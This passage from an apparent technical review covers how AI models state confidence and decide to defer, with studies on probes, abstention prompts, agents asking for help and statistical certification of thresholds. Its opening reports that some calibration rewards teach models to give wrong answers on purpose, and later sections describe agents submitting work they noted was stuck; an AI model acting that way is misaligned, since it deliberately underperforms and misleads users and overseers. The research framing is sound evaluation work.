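*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that other combinations of rewards can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the reward is 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly states 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it instead gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence near zero, its reward is about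 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

The Brier penalty can still allow this even though it is bounded, contrary to what *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests. Tan and colleagues prove that the penalty is safe only if it counts no more than correctness. If it counts double, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so failing on purpose is again better. In their experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards learned to fail on purpose on some questions.

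Ordinary fine-tuning on examples has produced uneven gains. Tao and colleagues drew ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 questions and measured how much they varied. They then trained the model on 8,000 answers whose hedges matched that variation. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ROC area of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the harder SimpleQA, the area rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 and the ECE stayed at about 0.76.

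After this training, one answer on NQ-Open contains about as much information as ten samples did before. But if the model repeats a misconception across all ten samples, the training teaches it to sound sure of that misconception. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that reflects sample agreement. The preregistered test failed, although the paper reports a later fix.

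### Token probabilities and internal activity

Deployers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to the words in its answer can use them instead of asking the model for a confidence number. Studies disagree about which signal is better, and Kim and Kang found a reason. They tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept every answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before it when they measured the answer's probability.

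When the probabilities were measured after the bare question, their average ROC area was 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. When they were measured after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the area rose to 0.76, so they ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations. A deployer should therefore measure the probabilities after the original prompt.

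Word probabilities also improved coverage in FermiEval. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini gave to each power of ten, coverage at the 90% level rose from 63% to 85%. But the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, so the ranges must have become much wider. At the 99% level the score improved, although coverage was still only 90%.

Another signal comes from a probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, like the one Cho and colleagues used. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested one on a small forecasting model. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The probe cut the ECE from 0.093 to 0.044, but the ROC areas were practically equal, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe would therefore add little to a gate whose threshold is chosen on past cases.

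In other studies, the probe also ranks answers better. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained probes on one set of trivia questions and found that they beat stated confidence on every measure. On a new set of questions, the probe's ECE barely changed, while the ECE of stated confidence more than doubled. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), by contrast, the best probe's ECE before recalibration was only slightly lower than that of the best signal from the model's output (0.125 against 0.130). After recalibration, a probe had the lowest Brier score, but only by a small margin.

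Miao and Ungar argue that models contain accurate information about how likely they are to be right, but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. They found that the directions in a model's activity for accuracy and stated confidence are almost perpendicular, so they used a probe to estimate the chance of being right and then adjusted the activity until the stated confidence matched that estimate. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because activity along two such directions can still rise and fall together. A deployer who has the probe's estimate can also send it directly to the deferral gate, without changing the model's stated confidence.

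Stated confidence may still provide information that the other signals lack. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) asks whether it merely repeats the word probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. Only a separate evaluation could flag an answer whose words had high probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites evidence that stated confidence varies in ways that word probabilities don't explain. If some of that variation tracks errors, a classifier that uses both signals should rank answers better than either signal alone. A deployer can test this on cases with known answers.

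## Testing the deferral decision itself

A signal with a good ROC area and Brier score can still fail at the one threshold a gate uses, as Signal D did at a 5% error budget. Many systems have no separate gate and instead let the model decide when to answer "I don't know" or call a person. Those decisions may not follow from the model's stated confidence, so the deployer has to test them directly.

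### When the model makes the choice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families against records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a comment as toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. Each model was then given its own prediction and chose to act on it or defer. To separate a model's caution from its estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers supplied an accuracy in the prompt, for example by stating that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved.

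For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the deferral rates and found the accuracy at which the model deferred half the time. By the cost rule, each of these implicit thresholds is right for one ratio of error cost to review cost:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it suits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
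| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line never drops to 50%, so the model would usually defer even a prediction certain to be right. Model size doesn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Nobody had told the models how serious errors would be, so none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt would drastically change its deferral policy without meaning to.

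The researchers then removed the accuracy from the prompt and found the stated accuracy that would have produced the same deferral rate. They treat this as the model's estimate of its own accuracy, and it was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect, since a model may also defer less simply because the prompt no longer mentions errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its average accuracy of 78%, but individual estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. The estimates also don't predict how cautious a model is. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate (97%) and yet a threshold above 100%.

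The next experiment told the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as a deferral, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often they made the correct choice between acting and deferring, given the accuracy in the prompt:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no thinking | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
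| Costs stated and more thinking | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Rows without stated costs are a harsh baseline because the models were scored against a cost ratio they were not given. With the combination, Qwen was still wrong in a fifth of cases and GPT-5-mini in an eighth, though the task requires only comparing a supplied number with 75%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to about 100%, including on the film task, which was not in its training data, though a one-line program would do as well. When the researchers withheld the accuracy, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84%, which still overstates its ability because the test averaged over cost ratios from 2 to 50. With a made-up accuracy of 80%, the model always acts at a ratio of 2 and always defers at 8 or more, which is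 usually right regardless of the case. At a ratio of 4, where the right decision depends on the case, it was right only 48–68% of the time. The training taught the model to apply the rule but not to recognize when its own predictions fail.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

In research on question answering, withholding an answer is called abstention, and it becomes deferral if a person takes over the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. The study then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, and the model abstained about half the time when that confidence was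 77%.

To test for causation, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that pattern while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers had defined high confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option, so the pattern may partly represent the choice to abstain. The GPT-4o result doesn't have this problem, because they measured confidence before the model had the option to abstain.

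A model can base abstention on its confidence and still abstain on the wrong questions. When pushed hardest towards low confidence, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and still got 41% of those wrong, compared with 46% when it answered nearly all of them. Without any such push, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its error rate fell only from 36% to 31%.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The part of stated confidence not explained by the models' word probabilities still predicted the choice but was nearly useless for spotting errors. The four non-reasoning models withheld wrong answers only 3 to 22 percentage points more often than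 right ones. A model can therefore act consistently on its stated confidence and still defer the wrong cases.

### Thresholds and incentives in the prompt

Writing the threshold into the prompt gives the deployer only loose control over when the model abstains. According to a model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o abstains half the time at 80% confidence when the instructed threshold is 46%. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

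Stating a penalty for errors can have even less effect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, the models kept answering almost every question, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

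Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold outside the model, using the confidence each model had stated. This improved the scores of all ten models. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's normalised score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Because the models were overconfident, too many wrong answers still passed the threshold for this method to do better than deferring every question.

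Rewarding abstention works better than punishing errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) announced a payoff of one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. They also asked for a confidence level and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. Without the announced payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong.

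Their test also makes the model give its best guess after each abstention, which shows whether the answers it withheld were right or wrong. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. An outside threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to accept the same number of answers, did slightly better, withholding 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. The full prompt beat the outside threshold for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and did so by a wide margin for the much older Llama 3 8B, so neither method is always best.

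However, a deployer can't expect to reach a target error rate by calculating payoffs, because the model responds to the mention of a reward without working out what the numbers imply. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for errors from 1 to 100. This raised the confidence needed to justify an answer from 70% to over 99%, but the share of wrong answers the model withheld stayed at 47–48%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, abstaining earned more points than a right answer, so the model should never have answered. It still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

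### A gate for brain scans

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested the outside gate described at the start, with eight open-weight models and 3,888 slices. 1,206 slices came from 150 glioma patients and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers. Of the patients' slices, 70% showed a tumour or a change caused by treatment. They tried every possible threshold on the patients' slices and recorded the largest share of slices that each model could handle within an error budget.

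At a 5% budget, no threshold worked for any model. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of slices, and the other models could keep at most 2.5%. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the outcomes, which favours the gate. The failure at 5% is therefore strong evidence against the gate, and the 24.4% figure is probably optimistic.

Some "errors" may be reasonable answers about slices that didn't show the lesion. To check this, the researchers repeated the test for four models with only large lesions and with negative slices far from any lesion. All four still failed to meet the 5% budget. Results at the looser budgets were less stable. At 20%, the share that GLM-4.6V-Flash could keep rose from 2.5% to 56%.

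Stated confidence also gave little warning of the hardest cases. The models found between 3% and 46% of the smallest lesions. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its mean confidence rose only from 95% to 96%.

### Confidence in an answer or in a case

Confidence can correlate with correctness even if the model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. It may simply state "tumour" more confidently than "no tumour", in a clinic where "tumour" is more often right. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this effect from real knowledge of errors by splitting the covariance between confidence c and correctness z (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

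Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(a₁ − a₀) + q Cov(c, z | yes) + (1 − q) Cov(c, z | no).

Here q is the share of "yes, tumour" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean confidence of "yes" and "no" answers, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The formula holds because any covariance equals the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the group means. The first term depends only on which answer the model gives. The other two are positive when, among answers with the same wording, right ones get more confidence than wrong ones.

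Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged about 0.97 for "yes" and 0.905 for "no", whether or not the answer was right. On these averages, which pool both populations, the within-answer terms are therefore close to zero. Among patients, 52% of its answers were "yes", and 83% of those were right, compared with about 44% of "no" answers. The first term is therefore 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.065 × 0.39, or about +0.006. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the last factor becomes −1 and the term is about −0.016. Higher confidence now goes with errors, even though the model's behaviour is the same. The measured correlation changed sign between the two populations for all eight models, although for two of them it was close to zero.

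The two groups of scans also differ in other ways. For example, the skull had been removed only from the patients' images. To isolate the effect of the mix of cases, the researchers reweighted the patients' slices and kept each model's ability to recognise tumours fixed. When the share of positive slices fell from 70% to 10%, the share of Gemma's "yes" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%.

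A gate that mostly separates "yes" from "no" needs no confidence at all. The natural baseline is an answer-only rule, which accepts every "yes", every "no" or everything, whichever handles the most cases within the budget:

| Share of patients' slices kept | Gate, 10% budget | Gate, 20% budget | Answer-only rule, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 57.8% | 0% |
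| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 35.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

MedGemma's confidence appears to be higher for "no" answers, only 38% of which are right, so a confidence threshold accepts its worst answers first. Qwen's gate looks far better than the answer-only rule, but the error rate of its "yes" answers is only a quarter of a percentage point over the 20% budget, so discarding a few of them is enough to meet it. Gemma's result at the 10% budget is better evidence that confidence can help, because 17% of its "yes" answers are wrong and the answer-only rule would keep no answers.

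The ranking of models nearly reverses on healthy volunteers, so a hospital that validated its gate on healthy people would prefer the models that miss the most tumours. For example, InternVL2.5-8B meets a 5% budget on the volunteers without deferring any slices because it rarely answers "yes", but it recognises only 42% of the patients' positive slices.

### Agents that should ask for help

An agent on a long task has to decide repeatedly whether to continue or ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and programming tasks and removed or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, a language model that revealed a missing item only if the question targeted it. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share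 of gaps it asked about:

| | Database: all information given | Database: had to ask | Gaps asked about | Programming: all information given | Programming: had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |

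The success rates understate how often the agents ask, because a task fails if even one gap remains. An agent that independently notices each of four gaps 61% of the time notices all four only 14% of the time. But the best agent still missed two-fifths of the gaps in the database tasks, and every agent missed about two-thirds or more in the programming tasks.

The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong assumptions, and they rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A confidence gate might catch Claude's failures but would probably miss those of the GPT models. Checking only the original request would not be enough either, because Opus 4.6 asked about just 11% of the gaps when it could read the database request but not explore the database.

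Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

Newer agents still often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it asks when it should. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that the right time to ask also depends on whether the person is free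 and what other agents are waiting to ask.

Stated confidence could trigger deferral during a task, but on research tasks it becomes a useful predictor of failure only late. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence detected failure with an average ROC area of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first was a poor guide to the final answer.

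Even 0.85 doesn't make a reliable gate. The agents failed on 62% of the tasks. Deferring every final answer with confidence below 90% would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the deferred answers would be wrong. These averages imply that the gate would accept about 46% of answers, and roughly a third of those would still be wrong. Applied halfway through a run, the same threshold would flag nearly every run, and 64% of the flagged runs would fail, barely more than the 62% average.

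For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the run ends and restarting if the final confidence is low, which worked better than intervening during the run. This doesn't help if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file. Confidence earlier in the run was more informative in command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less. Halfway through these tasks, the ROC area was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

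Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to predict at each step how likely the whole task was to succeed. In two text-based games and a simulated shop, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained agent in both games. Hathidara therefore also compared attempts at the same task, and successful and failed attempts at the same step. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, and the agent was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Recognising hard tasks is enough to decide which ones to hand to a human at the start, but not to decide when to interrupt an attempt.

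### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for testing a gate before deployment:

1. **Test the complete system.** Fix the model version, the prompt and any stated costs, and repeat the test if one of them changes. If the model chooses when to defer, compare its choices with an outside threshold on its stated confidence at the same acceptance rate. Record its best guess on every deferred case, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it withheld errors or good answers.
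2. **Score each population separately.** A hospital should report the acceptance rate and the accepted-case error rate for cancer patients, routine check-ups and each other group it serves, and count missed tumours and false alarms separately. A population with only one true answer can't show whether the gate recognises errors.
3. **Compare the gate with simpler rules.** These include deferring everything, deferring nothing and, where the system chooses among a few fixed answers, the answer-only rule. For an agent, they also include a rule based on the step number. If the gate doesn't beat them within the error budget, its confidence signal adds nothing useful.
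4. **Choose the threshold on one set of cases and score it on another.** Do the same when choosing the answer-only rule. All slices from one patient must go into the same set, and so must all attempts at one task, because related cases tend to share errors. The held-out result is still only an estimate, and a guarantee requires a safety margin that depends on the number of cases.

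## Recalibrating the estimate and certifying a threshold

A deployer can often correct confidence scores or spreads that are too high or too low by comparing them with known outcomes. The cost rule then works as intended, because it treats the score as a real probability. But a correction that keeps the cases in the same order doesn't change the available combinations of acceptance rate and error rate. To stay within an error budget, the deployer also has to work out from the errors seen in a test how high the true error rate among accepted cases could be.

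### Rescaling confidence scores

Temperature scaling corrects a confidence c with a single number T:

new confidence = σ(logit(c)/T),

where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. If answers marked 95% are right 75% of the time, T = 2.68 makes the correction, and it also turns 99% into 85% and 80% into 63%. For a classifier with several classes, the software divides the raw score of each class by T, just as a language model does when it samples words.

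The usual way to fit T is to minimise the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is easy as long as the calibration set contains at least one error. If it contains none, the best fit pushes T to zero and every confidence to 100%. With a small calibration set, this makes an overconfident model more overconfident. One remedy is to forbid values of T below 1.

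Platt scaling adds a second number:

new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b).

Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 90%, but its answers are right 25% of the time. The logit of 90% is 2.2 and the logit of 25% is −1.1. Dividing 2.2 by a positive T always gives a positive number, so temperature scaling cannot bring the confidence below 50%. Platt scaling can bring it down to 25%, with a = 1 and b = −3.3. The logit of 100% is infinite, so both methods require replacing a stated 100% with something like 99.9%, and the choice of replacement affects the fit.

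Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, but it doesn't assume a formula relating the two. Suppose a model gives 100 answers each at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence, and gets 60%, 50% and 85% of them right. The answers marked 90% did worse than those marked 80%, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both 55%. The top group gets 85%. Because it is more flexible, isotonic regression needs more data than the other methods, and merging groups leaves fewer possible thresholds.

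Platt scaling is a sensible default for recalibrating the confidence that language models state. Temperature scaling, which became popular for image classifiers, often does poorly on it. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.568 on trivia questions. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. On exam questions, where the initial ECE was only 0.176, the two methods did about equally well. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling raised the ECE by up to 0.19, while replacing it with isotonic regression changed the ECE by no more than 0.03.

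### Correcting an ensemble's spread

For numerical forecasts, meteorologists commonly use nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, which fits a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × ensemble mean,

variance = c + d × ensemble variance.

They choose the four numbers that maximize the probability of past outcomes or minimize the CRPS. The first line removes bias and, if b is below 1, shrinks exaggerated predictions. In the second line, c adds uncertainty that all the members miss, and d stretches or shrinks their disagreement. If d is close to zero, the spread contains almost no information about the size of the error, and every case gets nearly the same uncertainty.

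Multiplying every spread by one constant is the special case with c = 0. It fails when error grows faster than spread, as Gallant and Wilson found for rivers. At the rate they measured, if the typical error is twice the spread on a quiet day, it is about four times the spread on a flood day, when the spread is ten times as large. Multiplying by 2 would then give about half the typical error on the flood day, while multiplying by 4 would give twice the typical error on the quiet day.

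Adding c doesn't help here. The correction factor for the rivers should rise with the spread s. With a positive c, that factor (the corrected standard deviation divided by s) is √(c/s² + d), which falls as s rises. A negative c would give a negative variance on the quietest days. Regressing the logarithm of the error on the logarithm of the spread would fit this pattern better.

### Conformal intervals

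Split-conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Suppose the hospital has 199 scans with known diameters, none of them used to train the networks, and wants 90% intervals. It finds the 180th smallest absolute error on these scans and extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new measurement. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 4.2 mm, as in the earlier example, that amount is about 6.9 mm, instead of the 3.5 mm calculated from the ensemble's spread.

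This works because a new error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 180th. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the half-width is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, coverage is at least 1 − α and, when there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

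The basic version is useless for deferral because every interval has the same width. To vary the width, the hospital can divide each past error by the ensemble's spread before sorting, then multiply the result by the spread of each new case. But this multiplies every spread by the same factor, so it has the weakness described above. If half the days were like the quiet day and half like the flood, a factor of about 5.2 would give 90% coverage overall, but 99% on quiet days and 81% on flood days.

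Intervals with guaranteed coverage can also be too wide to be informative. Sheng and colleagues had language models rate texts from 1 to 5 and used conformal methods to build 90% intervals for the human ratings. One method, which adapts the width to each case, covered 94% of ratings of a summary's factual consistency with intervals 1.15 points wide. But on four reasoning tasks with about 100 calibration cases each, its intervals were 3 to 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans only 4. Another method gave narrower intervals on those tasks but covered only 69% to 79% of the ratings, which is a reason to check the promised coverage on held-out cases.

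### Certifying a threshold

Suppose a gate accepts 20 test cases and gets all of them right. A system with a true error rate of 10% would manage that 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the gate meets a 5% budget. The Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934, measures how much a test result supports. If k of n accepted cases are wrong, the bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

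Σ C(n, j) × Uʲ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. Statistical software computes U as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With δ = 0.05, the bound lies below the true error rate in at most 5% of tests.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, 59 accepted cases without an error support a 5% limit at 95% confidence. A 1% limit takes 299. Each error raises the requirement:

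| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed for a 5% limit | For a 5% limit, choosing among 20 thresholds | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 | 628 |

The 59 cases must be ones the gate accepts, so a gate that accepts 60% of cases needs about 100 labelled cases. Planning for the minimum is also unwise, because a gate with a true error rate of 2%, well within a 5% budget, has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error. With 153 accepted cases, the deployer can allow three errors, and the same gate's chance of passing rises to 63%.

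The third column is for deployers who use the same cases to choose the threshold. If someone tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, and picking the best favours thresholds that did well by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the requirement rises from 59 to 117 error-free cases. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this correction with a list of thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the answers. As an alternative, it describes choosing the threshold on one set of cases and certifying it on another. The second set then needs no correction, so the 58 extra cases could be used to choose the threshold.

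In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) searched 100 thresholds without the correction and picked the most permissive one whose bound was within a 10% error budget. In 500 random splits of a set of science questions, the error rate on the test half exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of splits, instead of the intended 5%. The uncorrected search and chance variation in the test halves are more likely causes than the loose bound they propose, because a loose bound would make violations rarer.

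Using the observed error rate without any bound is riskier still. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an example with a 20% error budget and 25 calibration cases. The rule accepted as many cases as possible while keeping the number of errors, plus one for safety, within 20% of the number accepted. The true error rate, averaged over all possible calibration sets, was 20.8%. On real questions, the same rule's average never exceeded 20.2%. But a deployer uses only one threshold, and with an average so close to the budget, many of the individual thresholds probably exceeded it.

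Wang and colleagues propose a rule that guarantees this average, starting from a threshold already shown to be safe. In most of their comparisons, the rule accepted fewer cases than an established method that gives a high-confidence guarantee for the chosen threshold. Deployers who want assurance about their own threshold therefore have little reason to switch to the new rule.

A Clopper-Pearson certificate applies only to the system as tested, including the prompt and the program that reads the answers. It also assumes that the test cases are independent random draws from the cases the system will be used on, so 59 slices from ten patients do not count as 59 cases. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method only counts errors.

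### Eleven small models

Shen tested recalibration and certification together on eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer, producing 25,168 predictions. For each of the 22 pairs of model and task, Shen used 200 questions for calibration and the rest for testing. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options beforehand because the right one came first in all 817 questions.

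The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every pair, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy rose towards a confidence that hardly changed. The table shows seven of the 22 pairs:

| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | ROC area | Accepted at a certified 20% budget |
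|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 | none |
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 | none |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 | none |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.579 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 | 99.8% |
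| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 | 43.6% |

Temperature scaling could not work for the weakest models. If every stated confidence is above 50%, every rescaled confidence is too, so the ECE cannot fall below 0.5 minus the accuracy. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, this floor is 0.276, and the best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. In eight pairs, the search ran to the highest temperature allowed and stopped within about three percentage points of the floor. Platt scaling has no such floor, and it reduced the ECE in 21 of the 22 pairs, to as little as 0.015. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, which was already well calibrated. Where temperature scaling could work, the two methods were often close, and in five pairs temperature scaling was slightly better.

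The ranking stayed weak, with ROC areas from 0.47 to 0.66. The small models therefore have a low ECE after Platt scaling mostly because every answer now has a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy, as with Signal A.

Shen's procedure certified only three pairs of model and dataset at a 20% error budget, and none at 10%. Two of the three would have met the 20% budget without a gate, and the confidence signal lowered their error rates only slightly. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.2% of all questions and 8.1% of accepted ones, while the figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 12.1% and 10.8%. The gate was needed only for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where it reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% by deferring more than half of the questions.

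The small calibration sets explain part of the failure at 10%. With 20 candidate thresholds and all 200 cases accepted, the bound allows 24 errors for a 20% budget but only 8 for a 10% budget, an observed error rate of 4%. A system with a true error rate of 8% would need around 1,800 accepted cases for an even chance of a certificate at 10%. A good system can also miss a certificate by chance. Gemma3-12B had an error rate of 10.8% on the ARC test questions, and a model with that error rate makes more than 24 errors in about a quarter of samples of 200. The lack of a certificate therefore doesn't prove that a system exceeds the budget. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar procedure that also reports when it can't certify the requested error rate, which is more useful than giving an unsupported threshold.

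### Which cases a guarantee covers

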